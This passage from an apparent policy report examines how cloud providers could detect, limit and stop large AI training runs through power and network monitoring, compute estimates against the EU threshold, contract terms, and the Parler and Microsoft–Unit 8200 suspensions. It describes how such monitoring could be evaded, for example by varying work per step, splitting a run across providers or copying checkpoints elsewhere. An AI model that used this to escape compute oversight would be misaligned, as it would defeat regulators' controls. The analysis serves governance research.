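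Readings this detailed also make it harder to separate recording usage from looking at content. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of the models running on them. If AWS rebuilt a customer's model from power readings, it could hardly claim that it had not accessed customer content. CoreWeave's narrow clause expressly rules this out by forbidding statistics from which anyone could discover the customer's data. Readings taken once a second carry much less of this risk.

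Kimpson and colleagues detected training from the rhythm of its power draw. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results in a cycle that repeats about once a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in step. Their detector follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and needs only two power readings a second. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the detector. In small-scale training runs, that disguise required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

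The simulated data centre suits the method, however, because one job accounts for 90% of the AI computing's peak power. A commercial data centre may hold hundreds of customers, though a provider could address this by metering each large customer's machines separately. The detector also picks up a regular cycle in the power draw whatever its cause, so other work with a similar cycle triggers it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 paper, concluded that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. That now looks too pessimistic for detailed readings from individual chips, since Gargiulo and Kulp included 25 non-AI jobs in their tests. The conclusion still seems right for a meter on a whole building.

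Network records have been tested less, but they should be informative. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), large-scale training links thousands of chips through very fast connections, while running a finished model efficiently takes dozens or perhaps a few hundred. A provider operates the network, so it can see which machines exchange data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would keep a tamper-evident record of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, which inspectors could later check against the jobs the operator had declared. The device is still a design, and there are no results yet on how well it would catch undeclared training.

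### A training job on 10,000 chips

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. The provider can work out a ceiling from its billing records alone:

10,000 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If these average 40% of the maximum, which engineers call 40% utilisation, the job uses

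0.4 × 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for the developer. The ceiling is nearly eight times this threshold, and the more realistic figure is about three times. A single job that ran for the whole 90 days would stay below the threshold only if it averaged less than 13% of the chips' maximum speed, which would waste most of the rental.

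The bill would be nearly enough to show whether a training job crossed the threshold if the provider also knew that the customer had used the whole cluster for that one job. But the customer might have trained four models of equal size, each with about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and therefore below the threshold, or trained one model for four weeks and spent the other two months running it for users. A classifier could probably detect the second case. The 2026 experiments did not test whether a classifier could tell a single large job from four smaller ones running side by side, though records of which machines exchanged data would help.

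The provider could ask the customer about the job while it is still running. The upper bound on the job's compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on day 12, more than two weeks before the actual compute does, around day 30.

The true total is hard to measure. Nvidia's standard "utilisation" reading is the share of time a chip was doing anything. It can stay close to 100% in a job that reaches only 40% of the maximum speed, so a provider that put it into the formula would get more than twice the true total. The ceiling also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training, and that would raise the ceiling to about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The provider can't tell from the bill which format the customer used.

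### What the logs leave out

A provider could not tell the purpose of this job even from perfect logs. A bank training a fraud-detection model and a criminal group training a model to commit fraud could rent the same chips for the same time and produce much the same logs.

Usage records also don't show what data a model is trained on, and some rules depend on that. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A provider with only usage records could not have told which requirements applied to a customer.

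A provider also cannot tell from the logs whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The amount of computing is a rough guide to how capable a model might be, but two models trained with 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can differ greatly in how much information they can give about making pathogens. A customer could also retrain an existing model for a harmful purpose with a tiny fraction of that computing, which would not trigger an alarm set at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

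Finally, each provider sees only its own machines. If the customer split the 10,000 chips equally among eight providers, the ceiling at each would be about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Training one model across distant clusters used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer methods that need less communication make such splitting much more feasible, but describes the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain. A provider might notice its customer's cluster exchanging data with machines elsewhere, but would struggle to interpret the traffic unless other providers shared information. Rahman and Tajdari add that catching a split job depends on each provider correctly classifying its own part.

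The parts might also run on clusters that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of such clusters or lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins. Lowering the size would mean monitoring many more customers, most of whom have no connection to advanced AI.

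## When may a provider suspend a customer, and when has one done it?

Standard terms set a much lower bar for suspending service than for reading customer content, so a provider that is suspicious of a customer's training job can usually stop it without opening any files. Amazon used this power against the social network Parler in 2021, as did Microsoft against part of the Israeli military in 2025.

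### How AWS can cut off a customer

The customer agreement and service terms of AWS give the company five ways to act against a customer, with very different amounts of warning.

| What AWS may do | On what grounds | Warning and time to fix the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend some or all services (agreement, 4.1) | Security risk, possible harm to AWS's or other customers' systems, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Immediate, on notice |
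| Remove or disable content (service terms, 1.4) | Reasonable belief that the content is illegal, violates someone's rights or breaches a material term | Two business days; no prior notice if the content is illegal or may threaten the services, or if the law or a government order or request calls for removal |
| Terminate for breach (agreement, 5.2) | Material breach | 30 days to fix it |
| Terminate immediately (agreement, 5.2) | A ground for suspension that the customer cannot fix, or has not fixed within 30 days of suspension; changes in AWS's dealings with a technology supplier; compliance with the law or with government requests | Immediate, on notice |
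| Terminate for convenience (agreement, 5.2) | Any reason | At least 30 days' notice |

AWS's suspension clause covers more than its acceptable-use policy. Training a model to exploit software flaws might not break the policy, but AWS may suspend the customer if it reasonably determines that this use "poses a security risk" to any third party. It may also suspend a customer whose use "could" expose AWS or a third party to liability. AWS could therefore suspend a customer for training on pirated books if it decided that the training could lead to liability, without deciding whether it infringed copyright.

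Size alone is not a ground for suspension, but AWS can end any customer's contract without cause by giving 30 days' notice. If it gave notice in the first 60 days of a 90-day training job, the contract would end before the job did.

AWS can also suspend a single end user and leave the rest of the account running. A customer that learns an end user has caused a breach must immediately suspend that end user's access. A university that rents a cluster and opens it to outside research groups therefore has to enforce AWS's rules against those groups.

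A suspended customer still owes any fees AWS chooses to bill for the suspension period. It gets no service credits, which are AWS's compensation for outages, and the agreement excludes liability for the services being unavailable. A start-up that lost three weeks of training to a mistaken suspension would probably recover very little.

A developer whose account is terminated could also lose its model. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days and lets a customer that has paid its bills retrieve it. Neither promise applies when AWS terminates for breach or at a government's request, so the developer would then have no right under the agreement to retrieve its partly trained model. Under the service terms, AWS deletes content after an account closes, so a government that wanted to examine the model would have to act before the deletion.

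### Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave

Microsoft's product terms have long limited suspension to what is reasonably necessary. They also require reasonable notice unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately. AWS makes no such promise in section 4.1, but it may act similarly in practice. CloudPundit wrote in 2021 that AWS normally acts only against the infrastructure involved in a violation.

A breach of Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy may lead to suspension, termination or both. In October 2024, the company added a provision headed "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" to its suspension terms. Google Maps Platform, a separate product, gives customers an unusually short 24 hours to correct a violation after Google asks them to, and Google may suspend the service if they don't, according to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces.

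Under a change to its terms that ConductAtlas detected in September 2026, Google Cloud may also penalize a customer by billing for a full month if it finds "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and attempts to get around usage limits. A customer that lied about a training job to obtain more chips might well meet that definition.

A provider can also add new grounds for suspension while a long training job is running. Google's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), in the version submitted to a British government marketplace, generally delay material changes for 30 days, but changes required by law take effect immediately. At AWS, any change can take effect immediately.

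CoreWeave gives itself the most freedom to suspend customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* lets it suspend or terminate service if it decides "in its good faith discretion" that a customer has broken the policy, even by accident. The policy's list of forbidden uses is explicitly incomplete and includes content that creates a risk to public safety, which could plausibly cover a model able to help someone make a pathogen. AWS could suspend a customer over the same model only on grounds of "security risk" or "liability".

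If a customer who reserved chips in advance materially violates CoreWeave's terms, CoreWeave may suspend the customer's use of the chips immediately and cancel the order from the end of that month. It then refunds the unused part of the price, but recalculates the months already used at its on-demand rates. Suppose a developer paid $12 million for a year, the on-demand price was $1.5 million a month, and CoreWeave cancelled after six months. If CoreWeave deducted only the difference between the two prices, the developer would get back $3 million, which is $6 million for the unused months less $3 million for the higher rate on the months used.

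### A request can end service, but disclosure takes an order

AWS may terminate its agreement with a customer immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". But its confidentiality promise allows it to disclose the customer's files only when the law or a binding order requires it.

If a ministry asks AWS to stop a training job, AWS may end the contract that day, even if the ministry has no legal power to demand it. If the ministry asks for a copy of the model instead, AWS must refuse until the ministry produces a binding order or points to a law that requires disclosure. AWS must also tell the customer about the demand, unless the law forbids it.

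The AWS service terms let AWS remove content without prior notice in response to a government request, but only if AWS reasonably believes the content is prohibited. The termination clause has no such condition. It also doesn't specify which country's government may make the request, whether the request must be in writing, or whether the customer may see it.

The difference makes some sense for AWS, because ending a contract does not reveal the customer's secrets, and the clause saves AWS from arguing about whether an official's request was binding. AWS could already terminate on 30 days' notice, so the request mainly removes the delay and the customer's right to retrieve its content. AWS can also refuse the request.

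This arrangement is a convenient but crude way to enforce limits on AI training, because a government could have a training job stopped without learning anything about the model. An international verification body may not count as a "governmental entity", but a national regulator could make the request on its behalf.

CoreWeave's terms give it a broad right to read and disclose information, including to respond to a "valid governmental request". The word "valid" might limit this to requests with legal force, but the terms don't define it. CoreWeave may also tell regulators and "other appropriate third parties", without a request, about activity it reasonably suspects is illegal.

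### How providers enforce their terms

According to CloudPundit, providers enforce their terms faster and more harshly against customers who accepted standard terms with a click, because they know little about them. Some of this enforcement is automated. As recently as 2018, Google could terminate such a customer without giving them any way to protest, though it later changed this. Google also used automated enforcement to stop some click-through customers from mining cryptocurrency, although mining is legal.

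When a customer with a negotiated agreement violates the terms, the provider usually assumes it was an accident and helps the customer fix it. Large customers can also negotiate more time to fix a breach. Even a customer on click-through terms gets more latitude if it spends a lot and has a good history.

A provider that suspends a customer loses the revenue from that customer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 10,000 chips brings in $480,000 a day, so a provider would want to be fairly sure of its suspicions before suspending the customer who rents it.

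### Parler

On 9 January 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account the following night. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. AWS said that over several weeks it had reported to Parler 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler could not moderate its users effectively. AWS could read the posts on Parler's site, so it did not need to look inside the account for evidence.

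Parler sued, arguing among other things that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She pointed out that the next clause of the contract let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and that it could suspend for a breach. Parler had not denied being in breach. She also found little evidence for Parler's claim that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor.

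This was a preliminary ruling on whether Parler was likely to win. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court instead. The contract has since changed, and AWS may now terminate immediately for a breach only if the breach is "material" and the customer either cannot fix it or has not fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. A customer in Parler's position would have a better argument against termination today, but AWS could still suspend that customer overnight.

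The suspension kept Parler offline for about five weeks, until it found another host. AWS had offered to preserve Parler's data and help with the move, so Parler lacked only a company willing to run its site.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Its reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

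On 6 August, The Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of a later Guardian report, the recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre. People in the unit described the project's ambition as "a million calls an hour".

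Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's content. The records contained evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported "elements of" The Guardian's reporting.

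Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. That probably explains much of the difference between the two reviews. Microsoft presumably had the storage records in May as well, but it could not tell from them that the files were phone calls. The Guardian's sources supplied that fact. A provider that suspected a customer of training a model for a harmful purpose would probably need similar help from a whistle-blower or a journalist.

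Microsoft announced the outcome of the review on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft wrote that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary records no reply.

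Microsoft also announced changes to its own procedures:

- stronger human-rights checks before it signs national-security contracts;
- a review of how it oversees security clearances in some foreign markets;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national-security policies;
- more guidance for employees on what customers may do;
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously.

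These measures should help Microsoft avoid risky contracts and hear from its own staff sooner, but none of them gives it a new way to check what a customer is storing.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticised the review because nobody had examined the data, so it remained unclear exactly what Unit 8200 had stored and how it had used the material. That gap is real, but opening the files would have broken the privacy commitment that Microsoft was trying to respect. The case suggests that a provider can enforce its terms without opening a customer's files.

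### Moving the data elsewhere

According to the Irish Examiner, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's August investigation, about seven weeks before Microsoft's suspension. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

Israeli officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and one told the Associated Press that there was none to the military's "operational capabilities", according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. According to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), intelligence analysis could become less efficient in the short term, because the unit had also used Azure to process the data and find patterns in it. Replacing those tools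 would take time and technical effort.

The unit might have been able to stay on Azure instead of switching to another provider, because the Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of a campaign against Microsoft's Israeli contracts, welcomed the decision but complained that it covered only a few services for one unit.

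Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argued that private companies now hold "kill switches" over government surveillance programmes. He thought this could be a useful check where courts and internal watchdogs defer to the security services. But he warned that if companies used the power often, security agencies might stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones. He wanted companies to publish clear policies on when they would cut off service, and suggested that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in those decisions.

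Agencies can also keep using private providers but negotiate away the providers' right to suspend them. Israel had already done this in 2021 with Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Google and Amazon. According to leaked documents reported by The Guardian and summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google & Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*, the contract bars the companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of service. Both companies have denied evading any legal obligations. The Decoder reported that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had shifted much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

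Nimbus shows that a customer with enough bargaining power can remove the suspension clause. If a government trained its own AI models under such a contract, the provider could detect a forbidden job and still have no contractual right to stop it.

### Stopping a training job

Neither Parler nor Unit 8200 lost access because of AI training. But providers rarely publicise enforcement, as CloudPundit points out, so publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often providers stop training jobs.

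A suspended training job would be easier to move than Unit 8200's archive. Developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model so they can resume after a fault. A copy of a model with one trillion parameters takes up roughly 14 terabytes, including the extra data needed to continue training. Unit 8200 reportedly moved up to 8,000 terabytes within days.

With 30 days' notice, a developer could easily copy the model and its training data to another provider and continue. An immediate suspension under section 4.1 could lock the developer out of both, forcing it to start again unless it had kept copies elsewhere.

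A developer with copies would still need thousands of linked chips at short notice, which may be hard to find. But a second provider that had never heard about the suspension would have little reason to turn the developer away.

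## Do the largest AI developers rent under the same terms?

The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts. CoreWeave filed its contracts with Meta and OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and both give it less power over the customer than its standard terms do. The OpenAI contract restricts CoreWeave more than Meta's does, barring it from reading OpenAI's data on suspicion or cutting OpenAI off for breaking the acceptable-use policy. A monitoring clause added to a provider's published terms could therefore fail to cover many of the biggest training jobs.

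### How much frontier training uses rented machines?

OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the contracts for AI computing by value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) put OpenAI's share of that total at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion in mid-November. Microsoft and Meta followed with about $71 billion and $65 billion. These are face values and include optional amounts.

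Anthropic's recent spending is a better guide to present use. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went on research and development, which includes training but also experiments that never lead to a product, and less than a third went on serving customers. OpenAI also trains on rented machines. When CoreWeave and OpenAI expanded their deal by up to $6.5 billion in September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that the capacity was for training OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models".

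Google, by contrast, trains its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres, and Meta both builds data centres and rents computing. The contract values don't show what share of frontier training runs on rented machines, because they leave out computing that developers own and include computing used to run models for users.

Some developers lease chips without renting a cloud service. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom. A company that only leases out chips does not have to run the data centre, so it may have no usage records.

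### What Meta and OpenAI negotiated with CoreWeave

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023, and the one with OpenAI from May 2025. Both reuse wording from the standard terms that CoreWeave (2022) publishes, so many of the changes are easy to spot.

| Subject | CoreWeave's standard terms | Meta's contract | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading customer data | Allowed for several purposes, including investigating violations and protecting the public | Allowed to provide the service or obey the law, with a separate clause on fraud and security | Only under legal compulsion, after written notice |
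| Usage statistics | Allowed for purposes such as monitoring usage trends | Allowed for any internal business purpose | Only about CoreWeave's own performance |
| Breach of the acceptable-use policy | Suspension or termination | Termination if the breach is material and Meta doesn't fix it in time | Compensation for outsiders' claims, but no termination |
| Other grounds for suspension | Non-payment, among others | Emergency maintenance, security, a government demand that requires it, non-payment | A binding official order or demand, agreed maintenance, events beyond CoreWeave's control, non-payment |
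| Resale | Banned | Banned without CoreWeave's approval | Banned unless both companies agree |

The access clause in Meta's contract with CoreWeave leaves out two purposes that are in the standard terms: enforcing the contract and protecting the public. The standard terms let CoreWeave respond to any "valid governmental request", but Meta's contract requires a binding court order or subpoena.

CoreWeave kept the right to monitor Meta's use of the service, so it could probably run a workload classifier on Meta's cluster for its own purposes. Sharing the result with others would be harder. The contract lets CoreWeave use its statistics freely only if they do not identify Meta, and a verification body would need to know whose training job it was. The contract also treats almost everything CoreWeave obtains in connection with it as Meta's confidential information.

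If CoreWeave terminates the contract because of Meta's breach, Meta still owes the fees for the rest of the term, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by renting the machines to someone else. CoreWeave therefore has less to lose from acting against Meta than a provider that stops being paid when the service ends.

### If CoreWeave suspected OpenAI

Under its standard terms and its contract with Meta, CoreWeave has no obligation to assess customer data for material subject to legal requirements. Under its contract with OpenAI, it has no "obligation (or right)" to do so. If CoreWeave suspected that OpenAI was training a model that the acceptable-use policy forbids, it therefore could not open the files to check.

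OpenAI's contract also lets CoreWeave learn little from its logs. The statistics clause described earlier covers only CoreWeave's own performance. CoreWeave also promises not to try to derive the "underlying algorithms" of anything OpenAI runs, which would rule out reconstructing a model from power readings.

The bill would still show how many chips OpenAI had reserved, but that number is much less useful when the reservation lasts for years. Over four years, the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform at most about 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 125 times the EU threshold, which is enough to train one very large model or dozens of smaller ones.

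Even with proof of a violation, CoreWeave could not suspend or terminate the service on its own initiative. Its "sole remedy" for unlawful use or a breach of the acceptable-use policy is compensation from OpenAI for claims that third parties bring against CoreWeave, so it gets nothing if no one brings a claim. OpenAI still has a financial reason to obey the policy, because the contract's general limit on liability does not apply to this compensation. The limit also does not protect CoreWeave if it deliberately breaks its promise not to read OpenAI's data.

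If a new law banned certain training jobs, running one would automatically breach AWS's standard terms, and AWS could act on the breach. CoreWeave would still have to wait for an official order, because OpenAI's contract treats unlawful use the same way as a breach of the policy.

A limit on training might work better in the order form, the document that sets out what OpenAI is renting. A material violation of the order form is a material breach of the contract, which can lead to termination. But OpenAI would have to agree to the limit. If the same training was also illegal, OpenAI could argue that the "sole remedy" clause still protected it from termination.

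### Stopping a job by official order

A government could still stop OpenAI's training job, but it would need more than an informal request, which is enough for AWS to end a contract. CoreWeave may suspend service to comply with a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension, or with a "legally binding demand" from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates.

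An AI regulator whose powers covered only developers would not meet that second condition. The regulator could seek a court injunction, or try to rely on the clause about events beyond CoreWeave's control, which covers government restrictions. An international verification body has no authority over CoreWeave, so its own request would not be enough.

CoreWeave must tell OpenAI the reason for a suspension unless the law forbids it, and help OpenAI challenge a law-enforcement order if OpenAI wishes. It must also restore service as soon as it reasonably can.

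### New rules and new equipment

AWS can change its standard terms by posting a new version. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave incorporates the acceptable-use policy "in the form attached", and the unredacted parts of the contract give CoreWeave no right to change that policy on its own. Meta's contract with CoreWeave is less clear because it refers both to the policy on CoreWeave's website and to an attached copy. CoreWeave could argue that a new rule on its website binds Meta, and Meta could reply that it accepted only the attached version.

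OpenAI also has some control over the machines. CoreWeave's technicians have physical access because they carry out repairs in the data centre, but CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to change the technical specifications. Whether that would prevent CoreWeave from fitting power probes depends on how the order form defines those specifications. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses if it hands over the results, so in this respect it has more right to inspect CoreWeave than CoreWeave has to inspect OpenAI.

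The resale bans help with monitoring because they make it more likely that the company named in the contract is running the job. AWS had a similar ban in its 2017 agreement. But providers can agree to exceptions, and they also rent from one another. Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave and sells cloud services to OpenAI. If Microsoft ran one of OpenAI's training jobs on CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave's customer would be Microsoft, and the OpenAI contract might not apply.

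### What the redactions hide

The two companies blacked out several details of the OpenAI contract that matter for enforcement, including how long OpenAI has to fix a material breach and how long the "Termination Period" lasts. During that period, CoreWeave must generally keep providing the service after the contract ends. If the Termination Period is longer than 90 days, OpenAI could start and finish a large training job after CoreWeave had terminated the contract.

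CoreWeave's filing also lists the acceptable-use policy as an exhibit but doesn't reproduce it. The missing text could matter because exhibits take precedence over the main contract, and CoreWeave's public version of the policy allows suspension. But the "sole remedy" clause applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", so it would probably still protect OpenAI.

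The contract may cover only part of what OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. A loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha refers to a separate master agreement of 7 March 2025, the month the two companies announced their first deal, worth up to $11.9 billion. Ludlow (2025) reported in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* that the expansion they announced in May was worth up to $4 billion and runs through 2029. If the May contract governs only that expansion, it covers less than a fifth of the $22.4 billion total. The terms of the March agreement might be stricter or more lenient.

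### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its share-offering filing of 26 October 2026. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but Rijo's list of the exhibits contains no cloud services agreement. They therefore don't settle whether Amazon or Google may inspect or suspend Anthropic's training jobs. Anthropic also withheld details from the published agreements, such as chip prices and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. US rules let a company withhold information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

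Anthropic has disclosed more about payment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by early November the company had promised minimum payments to three cloud providers, due even if it left the capacity idle: about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. AIStockWire found in the amended filing of 10 November that Anthropic can end any of these deals if the provider commits a material breach and doesn't fix it.

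That exit right could make a provider cautious about enforcement. If Amazon wrongly suspended a training job and refused to restore the service, Anthropic might be able to escape what remained of the $110 billion commitment. The cloud contract determines whether a wrongful suspension or an unauthorised inspection would count as a material breach.

Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave to help build and run its Claude models, under a deal the two companies announced in April 2026. They did not disclose the precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Anthropic was in a good position to ask for protections like OpenAI's, but that doesn't show it got them.

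### Providers that invest in their customers or compete with them

A provider that owns part of its customer has an extra reason not to stop a training job. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to add up to $20 billion, and Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from Amazon to train and run Claude (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their clouds, according to Anthropic's announcement of the investment. If Amazon halted the training of a new Claude model, it could reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic and delay a product it sells.

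Broadcom is both Anthropic's supplier and its lender. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion in loan notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for the chips. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). As a lender, Broadcom depends on Anthropic's future income, much of which comes from new models.

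An AI developer can also own part of its cloud provider. OpenAI reportedly acquired a sizeable stake in CoreWeave, so CoreWeave would be enforcing its terms against a shareholder. Through 2032, Nvidia, another shareholder, must buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers don't use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This might reduce CoreWeave's loss if it had to stop serving a large customer.

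Investors have reasons to enforce the rules, since a disaster caused by Claude would hurt Amazon's stake far more than a delayed model would. However, investment does not necessarily give them control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carries no votes. Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12%. The providers' influence over Anthropic comes mostly from the money and chips they supply.

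Competition creates the opposite danger, that a provider will use its powers too readily. Google rents machines to Anthropic while developing Gemini, a rival to Claude. If Google could read Anthropic's training code whenever it suspected a violation, it could learn how its competitor builds models. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to negotiate strict limits on inspection, even if they are not doing any forbidden training.

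A rival could also use its right to end the contract. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a data centre in Memphis, and SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, a rival chatbot. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), which summarised a CNBC report on SpaceX's prospectus. If SpaceX ended the deal, it would lose a large customer but also take computing away from a competitor. If it cited a safety violation, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether that was the real reason.

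Outsiders may not know that a provider has such a conflict. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts. Only four of 18 business relationships were named by both sides. For example, Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but did not name it in the prospectus.

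## What may a provider not see or pass on?

A provider may know a good deal about a training job but not be allowed to share it. Its contract usually bars it from giving customer content to outsiders, and laws in the United States and Europe add further restrictions. Encryption can also prevent the provider from reading the content itself.

### What the contracts promise

Suppose AWS believed that a customer's unfinished model could help someone design a pathogen, and wanted to send a copy to an international verification body. Section 1.4 of AWS's customer agreement forbids disclosing customer content "to any government or third party", except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. The body would be a third party if it were not a government, so the ban would apply whatever its legal status. A request from the body would not bind AWS, and neither would a treaty that no country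 had turned into a legal duty for companies. Sending the model would therefore breach the contract, even if AWS had good reasons.

The clause has no exception for emergencies or public safety. A law that only permits disclosure isn't enough either, because AWS can comply with it without disclosing anything.

AWS's promise not to disclose customer content probably covers descriptions of that content as well as copies. If an AWS engineer read the training code and told the verification body what it did, AWS would have disclosed content even if it sent no files. Reporting that the customer had rented 10,000 chips for 90 days would not disclose content, because that fact comes from AWS's own records.

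Google's terms distinguish reviewing customer data from sharing it more clearly than AWS's do. Under its cloud terms of October 2025, Google (2025) may review customer data when it investigates a potential breach of its acceptable-use policy, but it may share that data only with employees, agents, subcontractors and professional advisers who need it and have agreed to keep it confidential. Google could perhaps hire a verification body's experts as its agents to help with an investigation. They could use what they learned only to exercise Google's rights or carry out its duties under the contract, so they could not report it to the parties to the treaty.

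Microsoft makes the most detailed promises. The April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum still governs subscriptions that customers bought while it was current. In it, Microsoft (2025) promises to reject outsiders' requests for customer data unless the law requires it to comply, and to try to send valid requests to the customer instead. Any such law must respect fundamental rights and go no further than is "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". Microsoft also promises not to give any third party "direct, indirect, blanket, or unfettered access" to customer data. A live feed of customer data from every large cluster to a verification body would break that promise unless the customers had agreed to it, and perhaps even then.

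Microsoft lets customers send in an independent auditor to check the systems that handle their data if Microsoft's own audit reports don't satisfy their legal requirements. The auditor may not see other customers' data, so a verification body could not use such an audit to find out what those customers were training.

| | AWS | Microsoft (April 2025 addendum) | Google (October 2025 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
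| Who may receive customer content | Anyone to whom the law or a binding order requires disclosure | Anyone the customer chooses; others as the addendum describes or the law requires | Google's staff, agents and advisers; others where legal process requires it |
| Notice to the customer of a legal demand | Required unless notice would be illegal | Required unless the law forbids it, with a copy of any law-enforcement demand | Reasonable efforts, but not if Google decides that notice could obstruct an investigation or endanger life |
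| Usage records | No promise of confidentiality | Protected if they contain personal data or count as the customer's confidential information | Protected only if they count as information the customer disclosed |
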